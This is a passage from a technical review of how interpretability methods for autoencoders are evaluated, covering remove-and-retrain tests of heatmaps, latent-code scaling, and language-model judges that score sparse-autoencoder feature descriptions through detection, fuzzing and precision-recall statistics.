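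But the direct check and the degradation score correlated only weakly and often disagreed about which class had the better heatmaps, and it isn't obvious which to trust. Šimić and colleagues object to such direct checks because a well-trained network may need only a fraction of the pattern. A heatmap that marks only this fraction is faithful but loses points for missing the rest. Knowing the pattern in the artificial data doesn't tell us which parts of it the network uses.

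### Inputs the encoder has never seen

Training does not constrain how the encoder represents a curve with hundreds of readings set to a constant. A large shift in the latent code may therefore occur because the input is unusual, rather than because those readings are important.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image classifier was right on 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information had survived the alteration, but the original network couldn't use it.

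Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They draw a heatmap for every image in the training and test sets, replace the pixels it ranks as most important, train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy. A good heatmap makes the accuracy fall quickly. Under ROAR, Integrated Gradients and two other basic heatmap methods did no better than choosing pixels at random, and usually worse, although all three had seemed to work without retraining. Integrated Gradients did best in Crabbé and van der Schaar's tests of encoders, which used no retraining.

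The encoder results may still be right, because ROAR measures something else. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the heatmap explains. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes from this that ROAR mainly shows whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

An experiment by Hooker and colleagues on artificial data illustrates the difference. Each example had 16 inputs, of which only four carried information about the label. They tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative inputs first. When they removed inputs in that order without retraining the model, accuracy dropped quickly, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained after each removal, accuracy held until the informative inputs started to go. They conclude that the test without retraining is misleading. But all 16 inputs also shared a source of noise much larger than the signal,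 and a linear model can use the uninformative inputs to estimate this noise and subtract it. Removing those inputs then damages the model's calculation. So although the ranking is wrong about which inputs carry information about the label, it may be partly right about which inputs the model uses, and that is what an explanation of an encoder should describe.

Retraining has a further drawback for encoders because a new autoencoder learns a new code. Its three numbers may be stretched or rotated versions of the old ones, or entirely different, so the distance between an old code and a new one is not meaningful. One would have to compare reconstruction errors instead, and these depend on the decoder. Retraining also takes a lot of computing time. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every altered dataset, and Schlegel and colleagues note that a run could take days or weeks with complex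 models.

ROAR also favours smooth heatmaps. When the removed pixels are scattered, the retrained network can infer them from their neighbours, but it can't when a whole patch is missing. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing one method's heatmaps raised its ROAR result to about the level of the two best methods. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so the gain came from the test's bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds a persistent bias towards blurry heatmaps in both ROAR and a related test, ROAD.

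Two newer approaches avoid retraining after removal. One, which Šimić and colleagues discuss, adds noise to the training data from the start and later uses the same noise to replace the removed parts of an input, so the network has already been trained on inputs altered in this way. This would be easy with autoencoders, since people already train some of them on corrupted inputs. Šimić and colleagues object that it doesn't help explain a model that already exists.

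The other approach compares the effect of replacing the most important points with the effect of replacing the least important ones, as the degradation score does. If the encoder reacts to the strangeness of the replacement values, both replacements should shift the code about equally far, leaving a gap close to zero. In the four-point example, setting the heatmap's top two points to zero shifts the code by 3.61 and setting its bottom two to zero shifts it by 1.00, a gap of 2.61. Šimić and colleagues refine the score by giving more weight to gaps that appear early, and they separately measure how consistently a method produces a gap across the dataset. This approach seems best for an encoder that is already in use, because it needs only a few extra runs and no changes to the encoder.

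### The scale of the code

The latent shift can mislead because the numbers in a code have no fixed scale, unlike the probabilities used in classifier scores. In the four-point example, multiplying the second latent feature by ten, which the decoder can undo, switched the best pair from points 1 and 2 to points 1 and 3. Even points 3 and 4 then shift the code by 20.00, although point 4 has no influence on it. Dividing every shift by the random reference doesn't fix the ranking, because the reference is the same for every pair.

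Rotating the code does not cause this problem, because the difference between two codes rotates with the axes and keeps its length. Removing points 1 and 3 changes the original code by 3 along one axis and 2 along the other, a distance of 3.61. After a 45-degree rotation, the changes are 0.71 and 3.54, but the distance is still 3.61.

An obvious fix is to standardise each latent feature by dividing it by its standard deviation over the dataset. Suppose the four points vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation is then √10 ≈ 3.16 for the first latent feature and 2 for the second. The table gives the latent shifts after standardising.

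| Version of the code | Points 1 and 2 | Points 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| Second latent feature times ten | 4.00 | 20.22 |
| Original, rotated by 45 degrees | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| Original, standardised | 1.26 | 1.38 |
| Second latent feature times ten, standardised | 1.26 | 1.38 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees, then standardised | 1.51 | 1.36 |

Standardising removes the effect of the stretch, but the rotation then switches the best pair back to points 1 and 2. The Mahalanobis distance solves both problems because it also accounts for how the latent features vary together. It gives 1.26 and 1.38 for every version in the table. Computing it requires a reliable estimate of all the correlations between latent features, which is easy with three features and thousands of curves, but hardly practical for a sparse autoencoder with tens of thousands of features.

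Both fixes also magnify latent features that barely vary. In a sparse autoencoder, a latent feature that is active on one token in ten thousand has a tiny standard deviation, so a single activation would dominate the distance. For such autoencoders, it is better to score each latent feature separately, against its own random reference. In the example, the first latent feature differs between points 1 and 3 by 1.5 times as much as it does between an average pair, and the second by twice as much. Rescaling the axes doesn't change these ratios.

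Sometimes the raw scale is the right one. Knab and colleagues' outlier detector finds dense groups of codes, so stretching an axis would change which parts it flags. If the detector works on the raw code, a test of what it responds to should use the raw code too. Knab and colleagues plot normalised distances but don't explain the normalisation. If they only divided all the distances by a constant, the balance between the three latent features didn't change.

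### The number of points and the random reference

A difference between heatmaps may not show up in their scores, depending on how many points are altered. The next table compares two rankings of the four points with the average over all possible choices of points, again with zeros as the replacement.

| Points altered | Ranking 1, 3, 2, 4 | Ranking 1, 2, 3, 4 | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
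| 2 | 3.61 | 4.00 | 2.64 |
| 3 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

The two rankings give different results only when exactly two points are altered, and once all four are altered, no heatmap can do better than a random ranking. It is therefore safer to score the whole sequence of alterations than a single threshold, and to stop before altering random points has as much effect as following the heatmap. Baer and colleagues stopped at half of each series. Šimić and colleagues also varied the size of the region altered at each step, and found that this mattered less than the replacement value.

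A test that alters one point at a time can also miss the importance of neighbouring points that carry the same information. Knab and colleagues' encoder uses max-pooling, which keeps only the larger of two neighbouring values. A simplified version is the code (max(t1, t2), max(t3, t4)) with the input (1, 1, 1, 1). Setting any single point to zero leaves the code unchanged, because its neighbour is still 1, so the test would score all four points as unimportant. Hooker and colleagues note the same limitation in ROAR, where accuracy may not fall until a whole set of redundant inputs has been removed, so they test several levels of removal.

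Redundancy also distorts the comparison with chance. In the max-pooling example, all four points are equally important, so no heatmap should beat chance. Yet a heatmap that marks points 1 and 2 shifts the code by 1, while a random pair shifts it by only 0.33 on average, because four of the six possible pairs leave a neighbour in place. The heatmap scores higher only because its points are adjacent. On a real curve, Grad-CAM marks long connected stretches, while shuffling scatters the same importance values over all 8,192 readings. Some of Grad-CAM's clear lead over shuffled heatmaps on the production line could come from this difference in shape.

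The bias can also go in the opposite direction, since hundreds of scattered zeros create hundreds of sharp spikes, and an encoder that responds to slopes may react more to these than to one long gap. Schlegel and colleagues found something like this on their small convolutional classifier: with the inverse as the replacement, even the best heatmap lowered accuracy by only 0.01 more than random points did. Sliding the whole heatmap along the curve by a random distance gives a fairer random reference, because it keeps the heatmap's connected stretches intact. In the max-pooling example, this raises the reference from 0.33 to 0.5. It also helps to use many random versions of each heatmap, because their scores can vary widely. In the original four-point example, a random pair shifts the code by anywhere from 1.00 to 4.00.

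Even a well-made random reference is easy to beat. Hooker and colleagues added a harder reference, a filter that marks the edges in an image without using the network, and the basic heatmap methods did no better than it. For force curves, an equivalent rule would mark the readings furthest from the average normal curve. Knab and colleagues' heatmap for a faulty part highlights the stretch where the curve breaks from its usual pattern, and this rule would probably mark much the same stretch. Unless changing the readings a heatmap marks shifts the code further than changing those the rule marks, the test gives no evidence that the heatmap shows anything about the encoder that an engineer couldn't see in the curve itself.

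## How can a written description of a latent feature be scored?

Researchers score a description by checking whether a reader who has only the description can predict when the latent feature is active. The reader, called the judge, is almost always a language model. Researchers can compare the judge's predictions with the encoder's actual output, so they don't need to know the correct description. A perturbation test on a single input can't show whether a description is right, because the description covers every possible input.

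Some published scores omit this comparison. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write descriptions and have a judge compare each one with an existing description from Neuronpedia, an online library of latent features. Their best system agreed with the library on 56% of 1,000 latent features chosen for their good descriptions. They acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish correctness, since the library's descriptions are also guesses from examples. For one latent feature, the library's description is "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the new system's is "forever". The strongest activations all fall on the word "forever", so a judge who counted this as a disagreement would penalise the better description.

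### Simulation

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation in 2023 to score descriptions of neurons in GPT-2. The judge receives the description and a passage, and predicts how active the neuron or latent feature is on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations, which is 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation.

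Suppose a latent feature has the values 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 on six tokens. A judge who predicts 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 gets a perfect correlation of 1, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. A judge who predicts 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 5 finds the right token but adds a wrong one, and the correlation falls to 0.63.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run it on a few passages, some with the strongest activations and others picked at random. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* objects that this sample overrepresents the strongest activations. The paper also argues that predicting exact values is mostly unnecessary. A sparse latent feature is zero on nearly every token, so predicting "on" or "off" captures most of its variation. On this view, a description is a classifier that separates passages that activate the latent feature from those that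 don't, and one can score it like any other classifier.

### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, the judge reads the description and a whole passage and decides whether the passage activates the latent feature. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines the score as

detection score = share of passages c for which ŷ(c) = y(c)

where y(c) is 1 if the latent feature is above zero on at least one token of the passage and 0 otherwise, and ŷ(c) is the judge's answer. The judge doesn't have to find the token responsible.

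In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens between markers and decides whether every marked token fits the description. The markers enclose tokens that activate the latent feature in some passages and random tokens in others.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built an open pipeline around these two tests. One of its examples is a latent feature from Google's language model Gemma 2 9B that activates on words containing "buff". The passages that activate it mention a buffer zone between Syria and Jordan, Civil War buffs, Easter buffets and Buffy the vampire slayer.

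The pipeline runs 10 million tokens of web text through the model and the encoder and records where each latent feature is active. It sorts the active passages, each 32 tokens long, by activation strength and divides them into deciles. A language model then writes a description from 40 of these passages. For one feature, when given only the strongest passages, it described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. When given a random selection, it wrote a broader description that also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy".

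For detection, the pipeline draws ten active passages from each decile, 100 in total, and adds 100 random silent ones. The judge sees five passages at a time in random order and marks each one 1 for active or 0 for silent. A batch might contain the buffer zone, the Civil War buffs, the Easter buffets and two unrelated silent passages, so the correct answer is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. A judge with the narrow description should answer 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and get three of the five right. A judge with the broader description should answer 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and get four right, because that description still doesn't mention buffets.

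The narrow description scored 0.74, or 148 correct answers on 200 passages, and the broader one scored 0.93. If the judge rejected all 100 silent passages, which is easy when none of them relates to buffers, it recognised only 48 of the 100 active ones using the narrow description and 86 using the broader one. If the test had used only the strongest activations, the narrow description would probably have scored very well.

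For fuzzing, an early version of the pipeline drew seven active passages from each decile, 70 in total, and marked five of each seven correctly and two incorrectly. In the passage "Attention Civil War Buffs! Join the Civil War", a correct marking encloses "Buffs" and an incorrect one might enclose "Join". A judge with the broader description should accept the first and reject the second, while a judge with the narrow description should reject both. Rejecting the second counts as correct, even though it doesn't depend on the narrow description capturing anything about the latent feature. The narrow description scored 0.80 on fuzzing and the broader one 0.95.

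A judge who accepted all 70 passages would be right on 50 of them, or 71%. For this version, EleutherAI therefore reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each of the two kinds of passage, which gives such a judge 50%. This mattered because the judge largely failed to recognise the incorrectly marked passages. EleutherAI suspects the task was too hard for the judge.

A description can score differently on fuzzing and detection, and the difference can show what it lacks. Every passage in fuzzing activates the latent feature, so a description that names the right token but not the right context can still score well. It should do worse on detection if the token is common enough to also appear in passages that don't activate the feature. A description that gives only the right topic should do better on detection than on fuzzing, because it helps the judge pick the passage but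 not the token.

Both scores need to be compared with a random baseline, as heatmaps do. Descriptions assigned to latent features at random had a median score of 0.51 on both tests, and descriptions of an untrained autoencoder's latent features had medians of 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. With the pipeline's usual settings, real descriptions had medians of 0.76 and 0.74. A random sample of passages doesn't always produce the better description. For another latent feature, a description based on the strongest activations was about food and leftovers and scored 0.89 on both tests, while one based on a random sample was a vague description about prepositions and articles and scored 0.54 on detection, hardly better than chance.

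The judge also must decide how broadly to read a loosely worded description. One worked example in the pipeline's prompt uses the description "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". In the answer key, a passage about a tackle and a guard is marked as a match but one about a defensive end is not, although all three are football positions. A wrong answer in such a case may be due to the description's wording rather than a misunderstanding of the latent feature.

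Researchers have adapted detection to other kinds of input. Passages of 32 tokens are too short for latent features that depend on the topic or style of a longer text. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses an autoencoder whose latent features have one value for a whole 128-token passage, and the judge picks out the passages that activate a latent feature from a set of four that do and four that don't. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), the judge, GPT-5.6-Terra, sees two images and predicts which one activates the latent feature more. The test covers 1,000 latent features with five pairs each. It excludes latent features that are almost never active, active too often or more responsive to backgrounds, so the scores don't describe a typical latent feature.

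*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) applied automated scoring of this kind to autoencoders trained on medical text. It reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. A latent feature for infectious mononucleosis scored 1.00 and one for taste sensations 0.94. But in a general-purpose autoencoder, a latent feature for the word "often" scored 0.98 and one for forms of "get" 0.99. These scores measure how predictable a latent feature is from its description, so even a feature with a perfect score may not be useful to a doctor.

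### Embedding, surprisal and generation

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes two further tests that don't require the judge to answer a question. Embedding scoring, one of them, uses a small language model to turn the description and each passage into vectors, then measures the cosine similarity between the description and each passage. A good description should be more similar to passages that activate the latent feature than to passages that don't.

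The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen active passage gets a higher similarity value than a randomly chosen silent one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and it doesn't require a cut-off between "similar" and "not similar".

Surprisal scoring uses the fact that a relevant description makes a passage easier to predict. For each passage x and description z, one computes

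information value = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

where p is the probability that a language model assigns to the passage after reading a description, and z₀ is the placeholder description "Various unrelated sentences". A passage about the Antichrist should become more probable after a description that mentions the Antichrist, and a passage about banking should not. The score is again the AUROC, with the information value in place of the similarity.

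In generation scoring, a language model writes new passages from the description, and the score is the share of them that activate the latent feature when run through the encoder. This is similar to the experiment that withstood Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgement, because the encoder's output, rather than a judge's opinion, determines whether each passage counts.

EleutherAI requested ten passages for each of 300 descriptions of latent features from GPT-2, and a substantial fraction of the descriptions did not yield passages that activated their latent feature. The passage writer may have been too weak, or the descriptions may have left out necessary context. A high score can also come from passages that cover only some of the contexts in which a latent feature is active. If a latent feature is active on "stop" after either "don't" or "won't", a writer might produce ten sentences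 with "don't stop", and the description would get a perfect score without a test of "won't".

### Agreement and cost

If the tests all measured the same quality, they would rank descriptions in the same order. The table gives the rank correlations between the tests' scores that *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found across 600 latent features.

| | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Surprisal |
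|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Fuzzing | | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

In this order, neighbouring tests correlate at 0.70 or more, and the correlation falls steadily as tests get further apart. Simulation and fuzzing depend on finding the right tokens, embedding and surprisal scoring depend mainly on the content of the passage, and detection falls in between. The first and last tests correlate at 0.20, so a description can rank near the top on one and near the bottom on the other.

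The choice of test can change which method of writing descriptions scores best. Descriptions written from the strongest activations scored lower than those written from all deciles on detection (0.72 against 0.74) and fuzzing (0.73 against 0.77), but higher on embedding scoring (0.70 against 0.68). These gaps are small compared with the spread among latent features. Agreement between tests also depends on the set-up. In EleutherAI's earlier experiments on GPT-2, detection and fuzzing scores did not correlate for descriptions written from random samples, perhaps because the judge was poor at recognising incorrect markings.

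Cost is the main reason to prefer newer tests such as detection and fuzzing over simulation. Judging five passages takes about 780 prompt tokens and 12 output tokens with detection or fuzzing, compared with about 24,000 and 1,600 with simulation. At July 2024 prices for GPT-4o mini, EleutherAI put the cost per million latent features at $125 for detection or fuzzing and $4,700 for simulation. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were $2,540 and $96,000.

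Those figures cover only five passages per latent feature. A detection test with 70 passages needs 14 five-passage prompts, which raises the cheaper estimate to about $1,750. Simulating the same 70 passages would cost about $66,000. Embedding scoring is the fastest method because its model has only 400 million parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters gave similar scores.

### Replacing the encoder with its descriptions

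A good detection score shows that, in a balanced sample, a description distinguishes passages where the feature is active from passages where it is inactive. The encoder's task is much harder because it sets the value of every latent feature on every token, and nearly all of those values are zero. EleutherAI later tested the descriptions on this harder task by replacing the encoder with a language model given the descriptions.

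The language model predicts the value of each latent feature from its description and the text. The decoder turns these predicted values into activations, which replace the original model's own activations. If the descriptions captured everything the encoder does, the original model would predict text as well as it does with the real encoder. In preliminary experiments, the replacement almost completely destroyed the original model's performance.

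The comparison has to be with the real encoder because even a perfect prediction of the code leaves the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which can be large. EleutherAI cites an earlier finding that inserting an autoencoder with 16 million latent features into GPT-4 degraded its performance as much as cutting its training compute by 90%.

To find out where the descriptions fail, EleutherAI divided the task into three parts, using an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 latent features, about 50 of which are active on any token. The first part is to identify the active features. Llama 3.1 8B received 32-token passages with descriptions of all the active features and 1,000 inactive ones, and predicted which were active on the last token. It identified 42% of the active features with descriptions written from all deciles and 34% with descriptions written from the strongest activations.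 Llama 3.1 70B reached only 44%. Giving the 8B model each description's fuzzing score raised its figure to 58%.

The original model can sometimes still produce coherent text when the judge misses half the active latent features, because the judge recognises strong activations more often than weak ones. When EleutherAI kept only the strongest 20% of active features at their true values, the model's predictions moved away from normal by an amount of the same order as with the full code. But the predictions changed drastically whenever the judge missed some of the strongest features.

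The method fails at the second part, recognising the inactive latent features. The judge was right on about 90% of them, but it wrongly marked the other 10%, some 13,000 latent features, as active, when only 50 should be. EleutherAI estimates that the judge would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. Counting only predictions made with more than 99.9% confidence didn't solve the problem, because about 170 latent features remained, and this selection included a truly active one only 1% of the time.

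For the third part, the judge predicted the strength of each active latent feature on a scale from 0 to 9. The correlation between its predictions and the true values was at most 0.21. So the descriptions contain very little information about how active a latent feature is once it is on, although on-or-off tests may capture most of its variation over all text.

This test is the strictest because the descriptions must replace the encoder entirely. It scores all the descriptions at once and mixes their errors with the judge's, so it can't show that a particular description is wrong. But it does help interpret detection and fuzzing scores. Latent features whose descriptions scored higher on either measure were easier to classify correctly, so these scores are useful for ranking descriptions. However, descriptions with a typical score of 0.76 may still fall far short of replacing the encoder.

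### The choice of negative examples

Most latent features are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so a random passage that doesn't activate a feature usually has nothing in common with the passages that do. Such passages are easy to reject, so a description can score well without capturing what distinguishes the feature from similar ones. EleutherAI proposed using near misses instead, which are passages that don't activate the feature but do activate another one with a similar decoder direction.

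Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used both kinds of negative. For each of eight language models, they tested 100 randomly chosen latent features, with up to 50 passages that activated the feature, 50 random passages that did not, and 50 near misses. Qwen2.5-32B wrote the descriptions and Mistral Small 24B served as the judge. The average AUROC over the eight models was 0.79 against random negatives and 0.68 against near misses, a loss of more than a third of the advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5.

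The near misses also narrowed the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring models from 0.11 to 0.07 and removed some differences entirely. Descriptions of Gemma 2 9B's latent features scored 0.83 against random negatives, compared with 0.75 for those of the much smaller GPT-2, but both scored 0.68 against near misses. Using only random negatives would miss that the descriptions for Gemma are no better than those for GPT-2 at telling similar latent features apart.

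*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) uses discrimination scoring, which tests how well a description distinguishes a latent feature from its rivals, the features most often active on the same texts. A judge compares pairs of passages, each with one passage for the tested feature and a near miss for a rival. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the tested feature's passage as the better match for the description.

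The paper also proposes a correction that takes less computation, which divides a description's detection score by the number of latent features with the same description. In one collection, "plural nouns" described 101 latent features, so a perfect detection score would fall to about 0.01. That seems too harsh as a measure of faithfulness, because the description may be accurate for every one of them. The corrected score is more useful as a sign that the description doesn't distinguish any of them from the others.

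Near misses can also lower the scores of good descriptions. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent feature stayed at zero on some passages with the prefix "al-". Those passages would make natural near misses, and a judge given the description "Arabic script" would wrongly predict that the latent feature is active on them. The penalty is fair because the description covers text on which the latent feature is inactive, but random negatives would almost never reveal the error.

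Random negatives are still common in 2026. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) argues that choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variance in scores. For each latent feature, it uses ten random sentences that don't activate the feature as negatives. Scores from papers that use different negatives are not comparable, even if both papers call the test "detection".

### The choice of judge

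A weaker judge gives the same descriptions lower scores. When Llama 3.1 8B replaced the 70B version as the judge, the median score fell from 0.76 to 0.69 on fuzzing and from 0.74 to 0.69 on detection. Scores fell about as much when the smaller model wrote the descriptions and the larger one judged them. EleutherAI found that scores from judges of different sizes correlate, so a weaker judge can still help rank descriptions, but its scores can't be compared directly with those of a stronger judge.

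The judge may also suit some writers better than others. With Llama 70B as the judge, descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.75 on both fuzzing and detection, almost the same as Llama's own. The two models may write equally well. But Llama may also be better at applying descriptions in its own wording, or the prompt, which EleutherAI had tuned for Llama, may have worked less well for Claude.

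Delisle and Tan address this by having Qwen and Mistral each write descriptions and grade the other's. They wanted to know whether latent features are easier to describe in their modified autoencoder, which they trained after removing one dominant direction from the activations. The table shows the AUROC for the 100 latent features that matter most to GPT-2's predictions.

| Writer | Judge | Negatives | Standard autoencoder | Modified autoencoder |
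|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Mistral | Random | 0.470 | 0.727 |
| Qwen | Mistral | Near misses | 0.411 | 0.633 |
| Mistral | Qwen | Random | 0.665 | 0.715 |
| Mistral | Qwen | Near misses | 0.629 | 0.619 |

Against random negatives, the modification helps whichever model is the writer, but the gain is 0.257 with Qwen and only 0.049 with Mistral. Against near misses, the gain is still large with Qwen but disappears with Mistral. The score of 0.411 is below chance, so the judge tended to prefer passages that don't activate the feature. A researcher who tried only one writer-judge pairing and one kind of negative could have reported either a large improvement or none.

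Delisle and Tan report the gain against random negatives in both directions for five of the eight models. When Mistral writes the descriptions and the negatives are near misses, the gain disappears for two of those five, GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B. The evidence that the modification makes these latent features easier to describe is therefore weaker than it appears from the scores against random negatives.

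We can't tell from swapping the roles why the results differ, because the swap changes both the writer and the judge. Mistral may write better descriptions of the standard autoencoder's latent features, or Qwen may be better at applying them. Having both models grade the same descriptions, including their own, would separate these two explanations.

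## Does the score catch descriptions that are too broad or too narrow?

A description can be too broad, covering passages where the latent feature is inactive, or too narrow, omitting passages where it is active. Most detection scores combine both errors in one number. On the samples researchers usually draw, that number barely changes even when a description is far too broad.

### Precision, recall and related statistics

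Every passage belongs to one of four groups. Let a be the number of active passages that the description covers, b the silent passages that it covers, c the active passages that it misses, and d all the rest. Then

recall = a / (a + c)

precision = a / (a + b)

A description that is too narrow has low recall, and one that is too broad has low precision. Neither number is enough alone. The description "any text" has perfect recall, and a description that fits a single active passage and nothing else has perfect precision. Two common statistics combine them:

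F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

intersection over union = a / (a + b + c)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of passages that are both active and covered, divided by the number that are active, covered or both. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two always rank descriptions in the same order. Neither formula contains d, but accuracy does, since it is (a + d) divided by the number of passages. For a sparse latent feature, d is by far the largest group.

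The Pearson correlation from simulation scoring also works here, with the prediction set to 1 for each passage the description covers and 0 for the others.

The last statistic, the area under the precision-recall curve, is for judges who give each passage a degree of match instead of a yes or no. One sorts the passages from best match to worst and moves a cut-off down the list. With R and P as the recall and precision of the passages above the cut-off at each step, the area is

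Σ (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) Pᵢ

The area under the precision-recall curve can differ sharply from the AUROC, which embedding and surprisal scoring use. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 passages are active, and that the judge ranks 400 silent passages above all of them and the other 9,500 below. The AUROC is 0.96, because an active passage outranks a silent one 96% of the time. The area under the precision-recall curve is only 0.11, because 400 silent passages rank above the first active one.

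Papers use these names differently, so a metric's formula is a safer guide than its name. The definitions above treat the latent feature's activity as the truth and the description as the prediction. One can just as well treat the concept as the truth and the latent feature as its detector, which swaps b and c and therefore precision and recall. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this, so its "recall" is precision by the definitions above. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, trace conflicting definitions in earlier work to the same choice. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the formula for accuracy but calls the result "average precision", which usually means the area under the precision-recall curve.

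### An example with 10,000 passages

Suppose a latent feature is active on 100 of 10,000 passages. Description A fits 90 of those 100, plus 10 passages where the feature is inactive. Description B fits all 100, plus 400 where the feature is inactive. The feature is inactive on four out of five passages that fit B, so B is a poor account of what activates it.

The table shows scores for both descriptions on all 10,000 passages and on a balanced sample, which has as many silent passages as active ones. The balanced-sample figures are the averages expected from a judge who applies each description perfectly.

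| | A, all passages | B, all passages | A, balanced | B, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Intersection over union | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Correlation | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

On all the passages, A scores higher than B on every statistic except recall. On the balanced sample, B scores higher on every statistic except precision, and its precision still looks excellent. The rankings differ because the full set has 99 silent passages for every active one, while the balanced sample has one. B's 400 errors are 4% of the silent passages, so a sample with 100 silent passages contains about four of these errors. A's ten missed passages are 10% of the active ones, and all ten are in the sample if it includes every active passage.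 B's accuracy on the balanced sample would fall to A's only if B covered 1,000 silent passages, ten times the number of active ones.

Changing the statistic therefore doesn't help if the sample stays balanced. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, warn that accuracy can mislead because latent features are silent far more often than active, so they report F1 instead. But they compute it on 50 active and 50 randomly chosen silent sequences, where F1 favours B just as accuracy does. *Beyond Token Scale* uses the harmonic mean of the share of active passages accepted and the share of silent ones rejected. A judge who accepts everything scores zero on this measure, but with four active and four silent passages, B would still get a perfect score about 85% of the time and A only about 65%.

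One of Quirke and colleagues' examples had a perfect score despite a visible counterexample. The description was about the verb "search" and its variants, but one passage, a list of book titles, contained the word "Search" with no activation on it. Another token in that passage was active, so a test that checks only whether a whole passage is active would count it as a correct match.

### Why rare activation hides the error

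Oikarinen and colleagues derive how much each statistic changes as the latent feature becomes rarer. Suppose it is active on a share γ of passages, and a description covers all of those plus an equal number of silent ones, so that its precision is 0.5. The extra passages make up γ/(1 − γ) of all silent passages. Balanced accuracy then falls from 1 by

γ / (2(1 − γ))

The overly broad description lowers balanced accuracy by 0.056 for a latent feature active on 10% of passages, 0.005 at 1% and 0.0005 at 0.1%. It lowers F1 by a third in each case. A description that covers only half of the active passages and no others lowers balanced accuracy by 0.25, however rare the latent feature is. Balanced tests therefore penalize descriptions that are too narrow much more than those that are too broad.

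Sparse autoencoders are close to the worst case. For a latent feature active on 0.1% of passages, a description could cover ten silent passages for every active one and still have a balanced accuracy of about 0.995. A wider autoencoder with rarer latent features could also get better scores without better descriptions, because random silent passages become easier to reject.

Rarity also matters when averaging scores over latent features. Quirke and colleagues compared ordinary transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output instead of reconstructing its input, with binary versions, whose latent features can only be 0 or 1. The binary versions scored as well or better when every latent feature counted equally. When each latent feature was weighted by how often it was active, the ordinary transcoders often did better, because the binary versions had more latent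 features that were active very often and hard to describe.

One remedy is to keep the balanced sample but count each of the 100 sampled silent passages in the example as 99, the number it represents in the full set. If B accepts four of them, the estimate is 396 errors, close to the true 400. The estimate for A is much less reliable. About nine samples in ten contain none of A's ten errors and give an estimated precision of 1.00, while a sample containing one error gives 0.48. Reliable estimates need either many more silent passages or a better way to choose them. For image models, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows human raters the inputs that are most informative for the estimate, then corrects for the uneven selection. This cuts the cost by a factor of about 30 compared with uniform sampling.

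Testing a description on near misses, as Delisle and Tan did, can also expose one that is too broad. But the resulting score doesn't estimate precision, because it depends on which near misses the researcher picks. B's accuracy would be 50% if they all came from the 400 silent passages that B covers, and 100% if none did.

### Removing and adding labels

The problem affects many methods other than balanced detection tests. Oikarinen and colleagues express 19 evaluation methods from the literature in one framework. Each method uses a statistic to compare two lists with one entry per input. The first list records how active the neuron or latent feature was, and the second records whether the description fits. The methods differ in the statistic, the data, the type of input (a passage, a token or a pixel), and the source of the second list (human raters, a labelled dataset or a model).

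A very common human study measures only recall. Raters look at the inputs with the highest activations and judge whether the description fits them. If a neuron responds only to pets, the description "animal" is too broad, but it fits all of those inputs and gets a perfect score. The study is popular partly because nobody has to label the thousands of other inputs.

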